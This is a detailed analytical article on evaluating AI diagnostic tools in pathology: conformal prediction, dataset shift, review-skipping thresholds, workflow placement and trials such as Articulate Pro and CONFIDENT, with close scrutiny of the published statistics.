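A 5% error rate is an average over all cases, and the errors may be concentrated in a few kinds. Suppose 950 of 1,000 biopsies show common conditions and 50 show a rare cancer. A method that gets every common condition right and every rare cancer wrong still meets a 5% error target.

The error rate is also higher among definite answers than across all cases. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both can't be wrong. If 50 of 100 biopsies get both diagnoses and the method makes five errors, the overall error rate is 5%, but all five errors are among the 50 definite answers, so their error rate is 10%. A viewer that displayed "cancer, 5% error" next to a definite answer would understate the risk by half.

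Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, including rare forms of prostate cancer and benign changes that mimic cancer. The AI alone got 44 of them wrong. With conformal prediction it got only 3 wrong, because it flagged 143 (80%) for review. These flags would be useful to a laboratory, but the AI still got 3 of the 36 unflagged biopsies wrong (8%), compared with 1 in 619 for ordinary biopsies. A definite answer is much less reliable when the tissue is rare, and the prediction set doesn't show when this is the case.

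Laboratories can reduce the problem by calibrating each diagnosis separately. Olsson and colleagues did something similar for grades, using 85% confidence for Grade Group 1, which had the most training examples, and 67% for the others. But each diagnosis needs its own calibration cases, at least 19 for a 5% error target and 99 for a 1% target. A hospital that sees a disease twice a year would need almost ten years to collect 19 cases.

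### New scanners, stains and hospitals

The argument about positions fails if new biopsies differ from the calibration cases. Olsson and colleagues tested this by training a version of the AI on images from only one make of scanner. They then tested it on 449 slides scanned on both that make and another, so that the tissue and stain were identical. Error rates stayed within their targets with the familiar scanner but exceeded every target with the other. They also missed their targets on slides from two hospital laboratories whose scanners differed from those in the training data.

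A laboratory can detect such a change quickly. Olsson and colleagues compared the AI's predictions on new slides with its predictions on the calibration cases. They could detect the change of scanner with 49 slides, and the differences in slides from the two outside laboratories with 10 and 12. A laboratory could run this comparison before it starts using a tool, and again whenever it replaces a scanner or changes a stain. The comparison can't identify which biopsies the AI got wrong, but it can show that the old cut-off no longer holds. The laboratory would then have to recalibrate with local cases. Recalibrating restores the error rate but doesn't improve the model, so if the model does worse on the new scanner, more biopsies will need closer review.

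Foundation models can still have this problem, even though developers train them on slides from many hospitals. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Marienwald and colleagues, 2024) found that the models' feature vectors contain distinct hospital signatures, even after software has adjusted the stain colours to a common standard. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) found that all ten public models it examined strongly represent the medical centre a slide came from. If one hospital in the training data sent mostly cancers, its signature could become a shortcut, like a surgeon's ink, and make a diagnostic model confidently wrong about benign tissue from that hospital.

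### Diseases outside the model's range

The mismatch is worse when the correct diagnosis isn't one of the model's options. LabMedica's *AI-Pathologist Framework Improves Accuracy and Reliability in Cancer Diagnosis* (August 2026) described TRUECAM, a framework from The Hong Kong Polytechnic University that flags such cases. The study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*. It tests TRUECAM on telling two lung cancers apart, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. According to LabMedica, the team has since applied TRUECAM to breast, brain and kidney cancers and to a task with 46 classes.

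TRUECAM adds conformal prediction to an existing model and changes the model so that very different images have very different feature vectors. The model's uncertainty can then rise as a slide becomes less like the training cases. TRUECAM needs only one run and was five times faster than an older method that runs the model many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

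It also discards tiles that don't help to tell the two cancers apart. Zhang and colleagues sorted the training tiles into three clusters and found one dominated by adenocarcinoma, one by squamous cell carcinoma and one with no clear majority. They removed the mixed cluster, which held two-thirds of the tiles, and accuracy improved. In two slides that a pathologist examined, the ambiguous regions included inflamed lung, supporting tissue and dead tissue. It is reasonable to ignore these regions when choosing between two cancers, but they could contain signs of a third disease, so a pathologist still needs to examine them.

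With a 5% error target, TRUECAM gave no definite answer for about 15 patients in the test set, and the number of wrong diagnoses fell from 14 to fewer than 4. With a 1% target, and before the step that discards tiles, 1.9% of the definite answers were wrong. This rate is above 1% because it excludes the patients who were given both diagnoses, an answer that couldn't be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then added an equal number of patients with cancers from other organs, mostly the bladder. No set could be right for these patients, because neither of the two lung cancers was the correct diagnosis. Without a check for unfamiliar slides, only 47.8% of the sets included the correct diagnosis, against a target of 95%. This is close to the 47.5% that would be expected if the method still met its target for the lung patients and failed for everyone else.

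The check for unfamiliar slides had an AUC of 0.949, but when set to catch 99% of the other cancers, it also rejected 39% of the lung cancers that the model could have handled. Most laboratories would receive fewer slides from the wrong organ. If 20 of 1,000 patients had a cancer outside the model's range, pathologists would have to review about 400 flagged cases to find them. Versions built on two newer foundation models separated the groups better, with AUCs of 0.967 and 0.984. The preprint doesn't test how pathologists respond to the flags.

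Another approach, *anomaly detection*, trains a model only on common findings and flags whatever looks different. Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues applied it to stomach and colon biopsies in *AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024). The ten most common findings made up about 90% of their cases, and the other 10% covered 56 diseases, including many cancers. Their best model, which had no training on those 56 diseases, separated uncommon cases from common ones with an AUC of 0.95 for the stomach and 0.91 for the colon.

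An AUC of 0.91 is impressive for diseases the model had never processed, but it means that if one uncommon and one common colon biopsy were picked at random, the common one would get the higher anomaly score about 9% of the time. A laboratory therefore has to choose between missing some uncommon diseases and flagging many ordinary biopsies. The method is likely to do worst on diseases that closely resemble a common finding, since it measures only how different a biopsy looks.

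### Thresholds that remove cases from review

Low confidence is a reason to review a case more closely, and some developers also propose reviewing high-confidence cases less. Guo and colleagues tested this with their lung model, PulmoFoundation, and the developers of BRAVE tested it for breast cancer. Both groups ran their models alongside normal care without influencing it, then calculated which reviews the hospital could have skipped. The case counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

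| Model and specimen | Cases | Cases with less review | Review skipped | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PulmoFoundation, biopsies | 250 | 172 | Second pathologist | 0 of 71 benign cases |
| PulmoFoundation, frozen sections | 271 | 225 | Second pathologist | 2 of 31 benign cases |
| BRAVE, biopsies | 882 | 678 | Routine review | 32 of 212 cancers |
| BRAVE, frozen sections | 107 | 75 | Routine review | 2 of 25 cancers |

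PulmoFoundation's threshold applies to confident calls of cancer. One pathologist still examines these cases and signs the report, but a second pathologist doesn't review them. This would have removed the second review for 68.8% of biopsies and 83.0% of frozen sections. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of cancer calls that were correct, was 1.000 for biopsies and 0.991 for frozen sections.

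The evidence for those values is weaker than they suggest. Guo and colleagues set the minimum PPV of 0.99 in advance, but they chose the lowest cut-offs that met it in these same patients. Only testing on new patients can show whether the cut-offs still meet that minimum. For biopsies, the published confidence interval is 1.000 to 1.000 because the researchers calculated it by resampling 172 calls that were all correct, so no resample could contain an error. When there are no errors in $n$ cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the error rate at about $3/n$, or 1.7% here.

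The PPV for frozen sections also depended on how common cancer was. Cancer was present in 89% of them, which left only 31 benign sections, and the model called 2 of those malignant. If half the frozen sections had been benign, the same error rates would have given a PPV of about 0.935. Surgeons use the frozen section result to help decide how much lung to remove, so a false call of cancer can lead them to remove healthy tissue unless the first pathologist catches it.

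Guo and colleagues propose a similar rule for stains. If PulmoFoundation confidently predicts from the H&E slide that an IHC marker will be positive, the pathologist might not order the stain. The rule would have deferred 323 of 726 stain orders, including 11 for stains that were negative. Guo and colleagues argue that one wrong marker matters less because pathologists interpret the five markers together. That is true when the evidence comes from five separate stains, but when one model predicts all five markers from the same tissue, whatever causes an error on one marker could also cause errors on the others. The pathologist would also lose a test that could have exposed the mistake.

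BRAVE's threshold goes further and would exclude some biopsies from routine review. According to the abstract, it safely excluded 76.9% of negative cases, with an NPV of 0.953. But the detailed results give 76.9% as the share of all 882 biopsies, or 678 biopsies. Only 670 were non-malignant, so at least eight of those excluded must have been malignant.

Based on the NPV, about 32 of the excluded biopsies were malignant, or nearly 5 in every 100. About 15% of all the cancers would therefore have missed routine review. Some might have been found anyway, for instance if a suspicious scan led to another biopsy, but "safely" is still the wrong word for a rule that excludes that many. The NPV looks reassuring partly because most of the biopsies were benign. Excluding biopsies at random would have given an NPV of 0.76.

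The developers had chosen the cut-off so that it would exclude no cancers among earlier cases from the same hospital, and it excluded none in a test set of 168. That set probably contained about 27 cancers, which is too few to support such a strict rule. A new cancer's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 28 positions among the scores of 27 earlier ones, so a cut-off just below the lowest-scoring cancer would be expected to miss about 1 in 28, or 3.6%. To keep the expected miss rate down to 1%, the developers would have needed at least 99 earlier cancers. The actual miss rate was 15%, about four times the expected rate, so bad luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The later biopsies may have differed from the earlier ones, or the model may have fitted the earlier ones too closely.

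A laboratory that adopted such a threshold could have pathologists read a random sample of the excluded biopsies. With 32 cancers among 678 biopsies, a sample of about 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one cancer.

BRAVE's developers also tested thresholds for extra review, where a false alarm takes up only the pathologist's time. They flagged biopsies that pathologists had called negative for a marker but the model scored as likely positive. For the progesterone receptor, which helps doctors decide on hormone treatment, BRAVE flagged 5 of 27 negative biopsies, including 2 of the 4 from patients whose tumours were positive at surgery. For Ki-67, it flagged 6 of 8 such biopsies, but it flagged about 13 of the 16 negative biopsies in total, so reviewing all 16 would have added only about three more and covered the two it missed. In some of these patients, the needle may have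 missed the positive tissue, which a second look at the biopsy can't correct.

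## Where AI enters the laboratory's workflow

A laboratory that buys an AI tool has to decide when the software runs and when the pathologist sees its output. A prostate cancer detector, for example, can sort the day's cases before anyone opens them, mark suspicious glands while the pathologist reads, or check a diagnosis the pathologist has already made. Its accuracy is the same in all three uses, but the pathologist is more likely to catch its errors in some than in others.

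| Placement | What the pathologist sees | What the pathologist still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality control | The slides, after any rescans | The whole diagnosis |
| Case prioritisation | All the slides, in an order set by the software | The whole diagnosis |
| Concurrent read | The slides and the AI output together | Whether to accept each finding |
| Second read | The slides alone, then the AI output | A first diagnosis, then whether to change it |
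| AI before IHC | The H&E slides and the AI output, before any extra stain | Whether to order the stain |

### Before anyone opens the case

A pathologist can see that a slide is blurred and ask for a new scan, but a detection tool may just return "not suspicious". *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) lists out-of-focus slides among the possible causes of missed cancers.

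Quality-control software is meant to catch such slides first. Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, describe a check inside Ibex Gastric, a tool for stomach biopsies. It cuts the scan into small squares at low magnification and sorts them into tissue, blurred tissue and background. The developers trained it on about 17,600 labelled squares, and its AUC for blurred tissue was 0.978. Laboratory staff can rescan the slides it flags. The check uses only the scan, so it can't detect tissue that the scanner left out.

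*Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Practice* (Flach, Fransen and colleagues, 2022) describes slide-viewing software at University Medical Center Utrecht that also tracks which tissue a pathologist has looked at, taking magnification into account, and marks slides that nobody has reviewed.

Case prioritisation changes the order in which pathologists read cases. In Wales, staff sort stomach biopsies into urgent and routine from the endoscopy findings and clinical notes, before anyone has examined the tissue. Aslam and colleagues ran the Ibex Gastric software on 848 consecutive cases at three health boards, after pathologists had reported them without AI. Forty cases had cancer or high-grade dysplasia, and 6 of those were in the routine queue. The software flagged all 40. However, experts reviewed only the cases where the software and the original report disagreed, so a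 cancer that both missed would have counted as benign.

Moving the six patients' cases from the routine to the urgent queue would have saved somewhere between 5 and 12.5 working days, which is a worthwhile gain. At the three health boards, the median time from taking the biopsy to signing the report was 26, 24 and 14 working days for routine cases and 13.5, 15 and 9 for urgent ones. Aslam and colleagues instead compare routine waits of up to 26 working days with prioritisation on "Day 1", which is less fair because Day 1 is when the case reaches the top of the list, not when the report is signed.

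Reordering a queue leaves the total work unchanged, though, so moving one case up delays others. Among the 361 cases in the routine queue, the software correctly flagged 6 cancers and 45 other significant findings and raised 15 false alerts, so about 66 cases would have moved ahead of the rest. This part of the study was a simulation, and no pathologist worked from a reordered list. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. *AI-powered case prioritization expedites review of malignant cases* (Chen, 2026), a poster from the company PathAI, reports that pathologists did reach malignant cases sooner with the company's sorting tool in a controlled crossover study.

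A sorted list also reveals the AI's result, because a pathologist can guess it from a case's position before looking at the slide. Reading a case sooner doesn't make the diagnosis right, either. The first pathologist had reported one of the six routine cancers in Wales as a benign ulcer. A senior pathologist looked again because of the AI flag, and a keratin stain confirmed adenocarcinoma. Moving that case up the queue would have produced the same wrong report sooner, unless the flag also made the first pathologist look more carefully.

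### What a second read can catch

In a second read, the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI output. In a concurrent read, the output is available throughout. The choice depends partly on regulation. According to Jia and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Paige Prostate Detect, the tool in the largest NHS study, for second reads only, while its British and European approvals cover both.

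Suppose a pathologist misses 10% of cancers and the AI misses 5%. Of 1,000 biopsies with cancer, the pathologist misses 100. If the AI's errors are independent of the pathologist's, it flags 95 of those 100. A pathologist who acts on every flag then misses 5 cancers, or 0.5%.

In practice, a tiny focus or a patch of crushed tissue is hard for both of them. Say that the AI still misses 50 of the 1,000 cancers, but 30 of those are among the 100 that the pathologist missed. Now it flags only 70, and 30 remain. The pathologist may also look at a correct flag and dismiss it. Let $p$ be the pathologist's miss rate, $c$ the AI's miss rate on the cancers that the pathologist missed, and $d$ the share of correct flags that the pathologist dismisses. The share of cancers still missed is

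$$p\,[\,c + (1 - c)\,d\,]$$

| | Missed by both | Flagged but dismissed | Still missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no flags dismissed | 5 | 0 | 5 (0.5%) |
| Independent errors, one flag in five dismissed | 5 | 19 | 24 (2.4%) |
| Shared errors, no flags dismissed | 30 | 0 | 30 (3.0%) |
| Shared errors, one flag in five dismissed | 30 | 14 | 44 (4.4%) |

The AI misses 5% of all cancers in every row, so a laboratory can't work out from a product's published sensitivity how much it would gain from a second read. The gain depends on $c$, which the laboratory could estimate by running the software on old cases that its own pathologists got wrong. Pathologists also sometimes drop a correct diagnosis of cancer because the AI flagged nothing (automation bias), and the formula leaves this out.

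According to *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, blinded re-review of slides by a second human reader finds more cancer, but laboratories rarely have time to do it routinely.

### Articulate Pro: the second read

Browning and colleagues tested both reading orders in live practice in the Articulate Pro study, at NHS hospitals in Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Their paper, published in May 2026, labels the hospitals sites A, B and C in random order. The pathologists all specialised in urological pathology, and each looked through about 20 training cases before using the software on patients. The study introduced the software in phases.

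| Phase | Cases | How pathologists worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 564 | Without AI |
| 2 | 59 | Second read, as a pilot |
| 3 | 386 | Second read, at sites A and B |
| 4 | 604 | Concurrent read |

Pathologists reported 1,049 of the 1,613 cases with AI. In phase 3, they did everything they normally would, including any stains, and locked their report in the study's software before opening the AI output. Before signing, they had to resolve any disagreement with the AI over whether the case as a whole was benign, or over the highest Grade Group, except between 4 and 5, which rarely changes treatment. They could order IHC or ask another pathologist, who could see both opinions.

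These rules triggered an extra review in 142 of the 386 cases, and pathologists chose to review another 16. The final report changed in 21 cases (5.4%), or one for every seven or eight extra reviews. Nineteen of these changes were to the Grade Group, which was raised in 12 cases and lowered in 7. Boards of pathologists, urologists and oncologists judged that five of the 21 changes could have affected treatment.

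| Before the AI | Final report | Possible effect | What the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 2 | Active surveillance became an option | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 3 | Grade Group 4 | Treatment more likely than watchful waiting | Hormones and radiotherapy |
| Grade Group 2 | Grade Group 3 | Active surveillance no longer on offer | Surgery |
| Benign | Grade Group 1 | Surveillance instead of a benign result | Active surveillance |
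| Benign | ASAP | Lower threshold for another biopsy | Blood-test monitoring |

Five in 386 is 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 3%. The study didn't follow patients long enough to show whether any of them did better.

Of the 21 changes, 19 were changes of grade, and the final grade matched the AI's in only 9 of them. In two cases, the pathologist had chosen Grade Group 3, the AI chose 4, and the final grade was 2. In another, the AI had agreed with the pathologist's original grade, and the grade changed anyway. In many of these cases, the AI contributed mainly by sending the case to a second pathologist. Grading varies so much between experts that a second opinion on 158 randomly chosen cases would probably have changed some grades too. The study had no such comparison, so it can't show how many of the 21 changes depended on the AI picking the right cases.

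The second read added little to cancer detection. Pathologists had already identified 319 of the 321 cases with a final diagnosis of cancer or ASAP. The published counts also imply that the software flagged about 24 cases that the pathologist had called benign, and that 22 of them remained benign in the final diagnosis. Browning and colleagues suggest that general pathologists may miss more and so benefit more, but the study included none.

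Site C was meant to take part in phase 3 but managed only 11 cases, because the data entry and mandatory reviews took too long. Much of that work was for research and wouldn't exist in routine use. Even so, a second read in which pathologists must resolve every disagreement adds work to more than a third of cases.

### The pathologist who waited

In the case that changed from benign to Grade Group 1, the pathologist was considering IHC for a tiny focus and expected the AI to support the request. The pathologist locked the report as benign without ordering the stain, then opened the AI output.

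By the study's rules, this counts as a cancer added by the AI, and it is one of the five changes that could have affected treatment. But Browning and colleagues write that the pathologist would have requested IHC anyway if there had been no AI output. The locked report was therefore a provisional answer from a pathologist who expected help from the AI, and it differed from what they would have signed without it.

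A second read is meant to protect the pathologist's independent judgment, but in this case expecting an AI opinion weakened it. If the software had missed the focus, the pathologist might have been reassured and never ordered the stain. One case can't show how common this is. To find out, a laboratory could hide the AI output for a random sample of cases after the first report, without telling pathologists in advance which ones. It would also compare how often they order stains before and after second reads begin.

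### Articulate Pro: the concurrent read

In phase 4, pathologists could open the AI output whenever they liked. Paige Prostate labels each slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it puts a crosshair on the most suspicious spot, and it can fade out tissue that it classifies as benign. It also proposes a grade and measures the tumour. Browning and colleagues compared phase 4 with phase 1, adjusting for the mix of diagnoses.

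| | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean turnaround without AI | 163.4 hours | 134.4 hours | 302.7 hours |
| Mean turnaround with AI | 130.6 hours | 140.1 hours | 274.3 hours |
| Adjusted change | −30.1 hours | +6.4 hours | −28.9 hours |
| 95% confidence interval | −40.7 to −19.5 | −7.8 to 20.6 | −61.1 to 3.4 |
| Cases with IHC, without AI | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with IHC, with AI | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |

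Only site A had a statistically significant fall in turnaround, the time from the specimen's arrival to the signed report. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* says that reporting was quicker "in some centres", which somewhat overstates the result. Site C's average fell by nearly as much as site A's, but site C had so few cases that the true change could easily be zero. At site B, a second pathologist reports every case before the weekly treatment meeting, and Browning and colleagues think that this schedule determines turnaround there with or without AI.

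About 25 of the 30 hours saved at site A came from the stage after the laboratory hands the case to the pathologist. Reading a biopsy takes far less time than that, so most of the saving must be waiting time. Fewer stains would explain some of it. But the share of cases with IHC fell by only 15 percentage points, so even if IHC delayed a case by two full days, the average saving would be about 7 hours. Pathologists may have picked cases up sooner or finished more of them in one sitting. Staffing or workload may also have changed.

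A before-and-after study can't separate these explanations. Data collection took about two years, and any other change in that time counts as an effect of the AI. At site C, only two of the four pathologists in phase 4 had taken part in phase 1. Browning and colleagues report no major changes to processes or reporting between the two phases. They adjusted for the diagnosis but not for how busy the laboratory was.

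The fall in IHC use is more convincing because it was large and happened at all three hospitals. At the old rates, about 90 more of the 604 cases would have had a stain. Yet only one of the eight pathologists who answered the final survey agreed that AI might reduce their IHC requests. But phase 4 had no check on whether pathologists were right to leave out a stain. The mix of diagnoses stayed similar, which is reassuring but can't rule out a few missed cancers.

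### How far to trust a negative result

Those eight pathologists valued the AI most when it flagged nothing, even though its NPV per case in phase 3 was only 76.7% at site A and 83.3% at site B. Most of the misses were ASAP, which the software has no separate category for. If only definite cancers count as misses, the NPV for the two sites together is 52 out of 54, or 96%, which may be closer to how the pathologists thought of it. *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, an earlier study of the same product in 100 patients, found an NPV of 100% per patient, with a lower confidence limit of 91%. Still, a man with ASAP could miss follow-up if the pathologist calls his tissue benign because of a negative AI result.

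In phase 4 the NPV looks better, between 86.7% and 100%, and all six misses were ASAP. However, using the signed report as the reference standard is a bigger weakness in this phase, because pathologists could see the AI output from the start and didn't have to investigate disagreements. ASAP diagnoses at site A fell from 9.2% of cases in phase 3 to 3.9% in phase 4, which could mean pathologists dropped doubtful findings that the AI hadn't flagged. But the share was 6.0% in phase 1, and at site C it rose from 4.8% without AI to 8.1% with it, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

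Two of the study's co-authors worked for Paige, which makes the software. Paige helped design the study and write the paper, but Browning and colleagues say it had no part in the analysis, and the British government paid for the work. The team registered the study four months after enrolment began, according to the registry entry, ISRCTN's *Examining the impacts of pathologists using the assistance of computer technology* (2022). The entry lists tumour length and the number of affected cores among the planned measures, but the count of 21 changes covers only diagnoses and Grade Groups.

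*Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review of the wider field, concludes that the evidence on prostate pathology supports evaluating AI under supervision more strongly than using it everywhere. Articulate Pro is consistent with that conclusion. It shows that specialists can work with the software in three quite different laboratories, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

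### Running the AI before ordering a stain

Pathologists order immunohistochemistry for prostate biopsies mostly when they are unsure of the diagnosis. Each stain means cutting the block again and paying for antibodies, and *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) notes that many of these investigations end in a benign diagnosis. An AI tool that resolves some of the uncertain cases from the H&E slide could save money and time, but the laboratory risks losing a check that doesn't depend on the software.

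Two trials in Utrecht, both called CONFIDENT, kept that check in place. CONFIDENT-B tested software from Visiopharm on sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes a breast cancer would spread to (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*). CONFIDENT-P tested Paige Prostate Detect on prostate biopsies (Flach, van Dooijeweert and colleagues, 2025, *Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). In both trials, the laboratory switched between working with and without AI every two weeks. When a pathologist using AI found no cancer on the H&E slide, the laboratory still did further staining on the tissue.

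| | CONFIDENT-B | CONFIDENT-P |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 190 specimens | 82 patients |
| IHC without AI | Only if H&E showed no metastasis | Alongside H&E |
| IHC with AI | Only if H&E showed no metastasis | On request, and for every negative slide |
| Relative risk of IHC per cancer found | 0.68 (0.35 to 0.88) | 0.55 (0.39 to 0.72) |
| Estimated saving on IHC | About €3,000 | €1,700 |
| Reading time with AI | 3 min 41 s per specimen | 139 s per slide |
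| Reading time without AI | 6 min 4 s per specimen | 112 s per slide |

Under CONFIDENT-B's rule, the AI could save a stain only by helping the pathologist find a metastasis on the H&E slide. About two-thirds of the specimens had no metastasis, and all of those needed IHC with or without AI. Pathologists using AI needed IHC to find 10 of 25 metastases (40%), and those without it needed IHC for 15 of 34 (44%), a tiny difference. The relative risk of 0.68 appears only after adjusting for the size of the metastases, because the weeks with AI happened to include fewer large ones, which are easy to see. The adjustment is reasonable, but a result that depends on it is fragile. Assigning each specimen at random might have balanced the two groups better, but the pathologists thought that switching from case to case would be impractical.

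The saving of €3,000 also does not include the price of the software. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues mention informal quotes of €1 to €3 per image. The 100 specimens in the AI group came to about 945 slides, so the software would have cost between €950 and €2,800, which at the upper end is most of the saving. They say that a saving of €25 per stain easily outweighs the price per image, but the laboratory pays for every image and saves only on some stains.

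The time saving is based on 27 stopwatch measurements, 23 of which timed the same pathologist. CONFIDENT-P found no significant difference in reading time, and the median was longer with AI.

CONFIDENT-P's larger fall in IHC use can be explained more simply by the trial's design than by good AI. The control group had IHC alongside the H&E slides, while the AI group ordered stains as needed, so the trial tested two changes at once. Pathologists without AI might have avoided many of the same stains if they had also waited to see the H&E slides before ordering IHC. Articulate Pro is the more relevant comparison for a laboratory that already orders IHC only when in doubt. CONFIDENT-P's design abstract also lists Paige as a research funder (Flach, Stathonikos and colleagues, in *The CONFIDENT-P trial*).

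In CONFIDENT-B, pathologists using AI missed 2 of 10 micrometastases (deposits smaller than 2 millimetres) on the H&E slides, and the stain used as a safety net revealed both. One was in tissue burnt by the surgeon's cautery, where neither the software nor the pathologist could have recognised it. The software had outlined the other in yellow and orange, its colours for low and medium probability, but the pathologist overlooked it. This is understandable, since the software drew about seven yellow outlines per slide, or more than 60 per specimen, and almost none of them were cancer.

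Based on these results, van Dooijeweert and colleagues propose dropping the stain for patients who had no treatment before surgery. For those patients, only deposits larger than isolated tumour cells usually affect treatment. Dropping the stain would save €7,500 to €12,500 per 100 specimens, compared with €1,500 to €3,500 if negative cases are still stained. They argue that the software found every larger metastasis except the one in burnt tissue. But pathologists using the software missed 2 of 14 larger metastases, and patients receive the pathologist's diagnosis. The pathologists knew that a stain would follow, and might look harder without one. A trial could test this by having pathologists commit to a diagnosis as if no stain were coming, and only then showing them the stain results for the negative cases.

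### Connecting the scanner, the viewer and the AI

That metastasis was overlooked partly because the AI outlines appeared in a separate viewer, where moving from one to the next was slow. Van Dooijeweert and colleagues want the main viewer to show the outlines as galleries of small images sorted by colour, as is already done in Utrecht for dividing cells.

A laboratory can run AI on demand or in the background. When AI runs on demand, the pathologist selects an area and waits for the answer. This needs little computing power, but the choice of area can bias the result. Software running in the background analyses whole slides before anyone opens the case. Flach and colleagues favoured background analysis in their 2022 plan for Utrecht, but it needs enough computing power for the busiest hour of the day and a reliable way to tell the software which slides to analyse.

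In Articulate Pro, the laboratory information system, the database that holds patients' details, test requests and reports, did that job. Jia and colleagues describe how it worked at one of the hospitals. The database used specimen and stain codes to pick out H&E-stained prostate slides. It removed the patient's identity, and the image went to Paige's software. The software then requested details about the slide, and a separate program translated this request into a form the database could process. When the analysis was finished, the result came back with a web address that the database used to match it to the patient. The pathologist clicked a button to see the result.

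Each of the three hospitals needed its own form of integration. At site A, pathologists opened the AI results directly from the laboratory database, which was possible because a local IT team maintained part of that system. Another hospital sent its scans overnight in a daily batch, and its pathologists opened the results in Paige's viewer. The third used a different make of scanner and Paige's viewer for everything. Site A was the only one with a clear fall in turnaround time. This is weak evidence that integration was the reason, since there were only three hospitals and they differed in many other ways. The explanation is still plausible, because a result that arrives after the pathologist has signed the report can't save time.

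Links like these can fail in ways that look very different to the pathologist.

| Failure | What the pathologist sees |
|---|---|
| The network or the AI server is down | No result |
| The analysis is late | No result yet |
| The slide has the wrong stain or specimen code | No result, because the software never received the slide |
| The scan is out of focus | Possibly "Suspicious tissue not detected" |
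| The result belongs to another patient | A result that looks normal |

A missing result does little harm if the pathologist notices it, and Jia and colleagues rate a delayed result as a minor risk. But the viewer has to make it obvious that the result is missing. If the viewer shows no marks both when the AI found nothing and when it never ran, a pathologist could mistake a failed transfer for a negative result.

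The last two failures in the table are worse because nothing looks wrong. Jia and colleagues rate missed and false cancers as moderate risks and list a mismatch between patient and slide as a possible cause of both. The ratings are based on the judgment of a team that included Paige employees, not on measured failure rates. The mismatch risk arises partly because the patient's identity is removed to protect privacy and must be restored correctly later. The hospital guards against a mismatch with a unique link for each patient, which the pathologist opens from that patient's record.

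Browning and colleagues excluded 14 of 1,660 cases (0.8%) because of problems with the AI platform, so their results cover only cases in which the software eventually worked. The true failure rate may be higher, because they didn't record technical failures systematically.

When the AI fails, pathologists are expected to report without it. That is easy during a study, when everyone has recently worked that way and the laboratory still has its old capacity, but harder if the laboratory has adapted to the software. At site A, the share of cases needing IHC fell from 39% to 24%. If the laboratory cut its staining capacity to match, a week without AI could bring about 60% more requests than it had planned for.

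## Whether assistance makes pathologists more accurate

Articulate Pro followed real patients, but its design made gains in accuracy hard to measure. Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from crossover reader studies, in which each pathologist reads the same archived cases twice, once with AI and once without, and researchers score both answers against a reference standard.

### How a crossover reader study works

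Researchers usually *enrich* the set of test cases rather than use an ordinary week's cases. If 5% of biopsies contain cancer, 200 biopsies include only ten cancers, and one extra miss lowers sensitivity by ten percentage points. To enrich the set, researchers add cancers until they make up about half of it, or pick cases that were hard to diagnose the first time. The results are more precise, but they describe the enriched set rather than routine cases. They also depend on the readers, since a tool that helps trainees may do nothing for a specialist who already gets 98% of the cases right.

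Half the readers should start with AI and half without. If everyone started without it, any improvement from practice would count as an effect of the AI. A washout period of several weeks separates the two rounds so that readers forget the cases. Memory can bias the result in either direction. A reader who remembers a case from the unaided round may do better on it with AI simply from seeing it twice, while one who remembers the AI's answer may reuse it in the unaided round, which makes the AI look less useful.

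The reference standard should be based on evidence that neither the readers nor the AI supplied, such as the surgical specimen that follows a frozen section.

The analysis is paired, so its result depends on the answers that changed with AI. Suppose a reader gets 80 of 100 cases right alone and 86 with AI. The AI may have corrected six errors and caused none, or corrected 16 and caused ten. The gain is the same, but chance alone would rarely produce the first result (p = 0.03) and could easily produce the second (p = 0.33).

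Two early studies had encouraging results. In Steiner and colleagues (2018), six pathologists looked for breast cancer in lymph nodes, and their sensitivity for micrometastases rose from 83% to 91% with AI. In Bulten and colleagues (2021), 14 readers graded 160 prostate biopsies, and their weighted kappa with an expert reference rose from 0.799 to 0.872 with AI. In both studies, readers using AI did better on average than unaided readers or the AI alone. Later studies have often not found that readers using AI outperform both.

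### PulmoFoundation's trial

Guo and colleagues tested their lung model with eight pathologists from one hospital in Guangzhou. Four had more than five years of experience in chest pathology and four had less. Each read 658 cases once with AI and once without, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The cases covered four questions: whether a tumour in a biopsy had started in the lung, whether a frozen section was benign or malignant, which of two common lung cancers a surgical specimen contained, and which organ a tumour had come from. When reading with AI, the pathologists saw the model's predicted diagnosis and nothing else from it.

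Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. In 477 pairs, the reader was wrong alone and right with AI, while the opposite happened in only 32. Median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

Guo and colleagues call this a randomised controlled trial, but they randomised eight readers to an order of conditions. They didn't assign patients to different care, so the trial can't show whether assistance improves patients' outcomes. The readers saw only a label, so their gain isn't evidence of whether explanations help.

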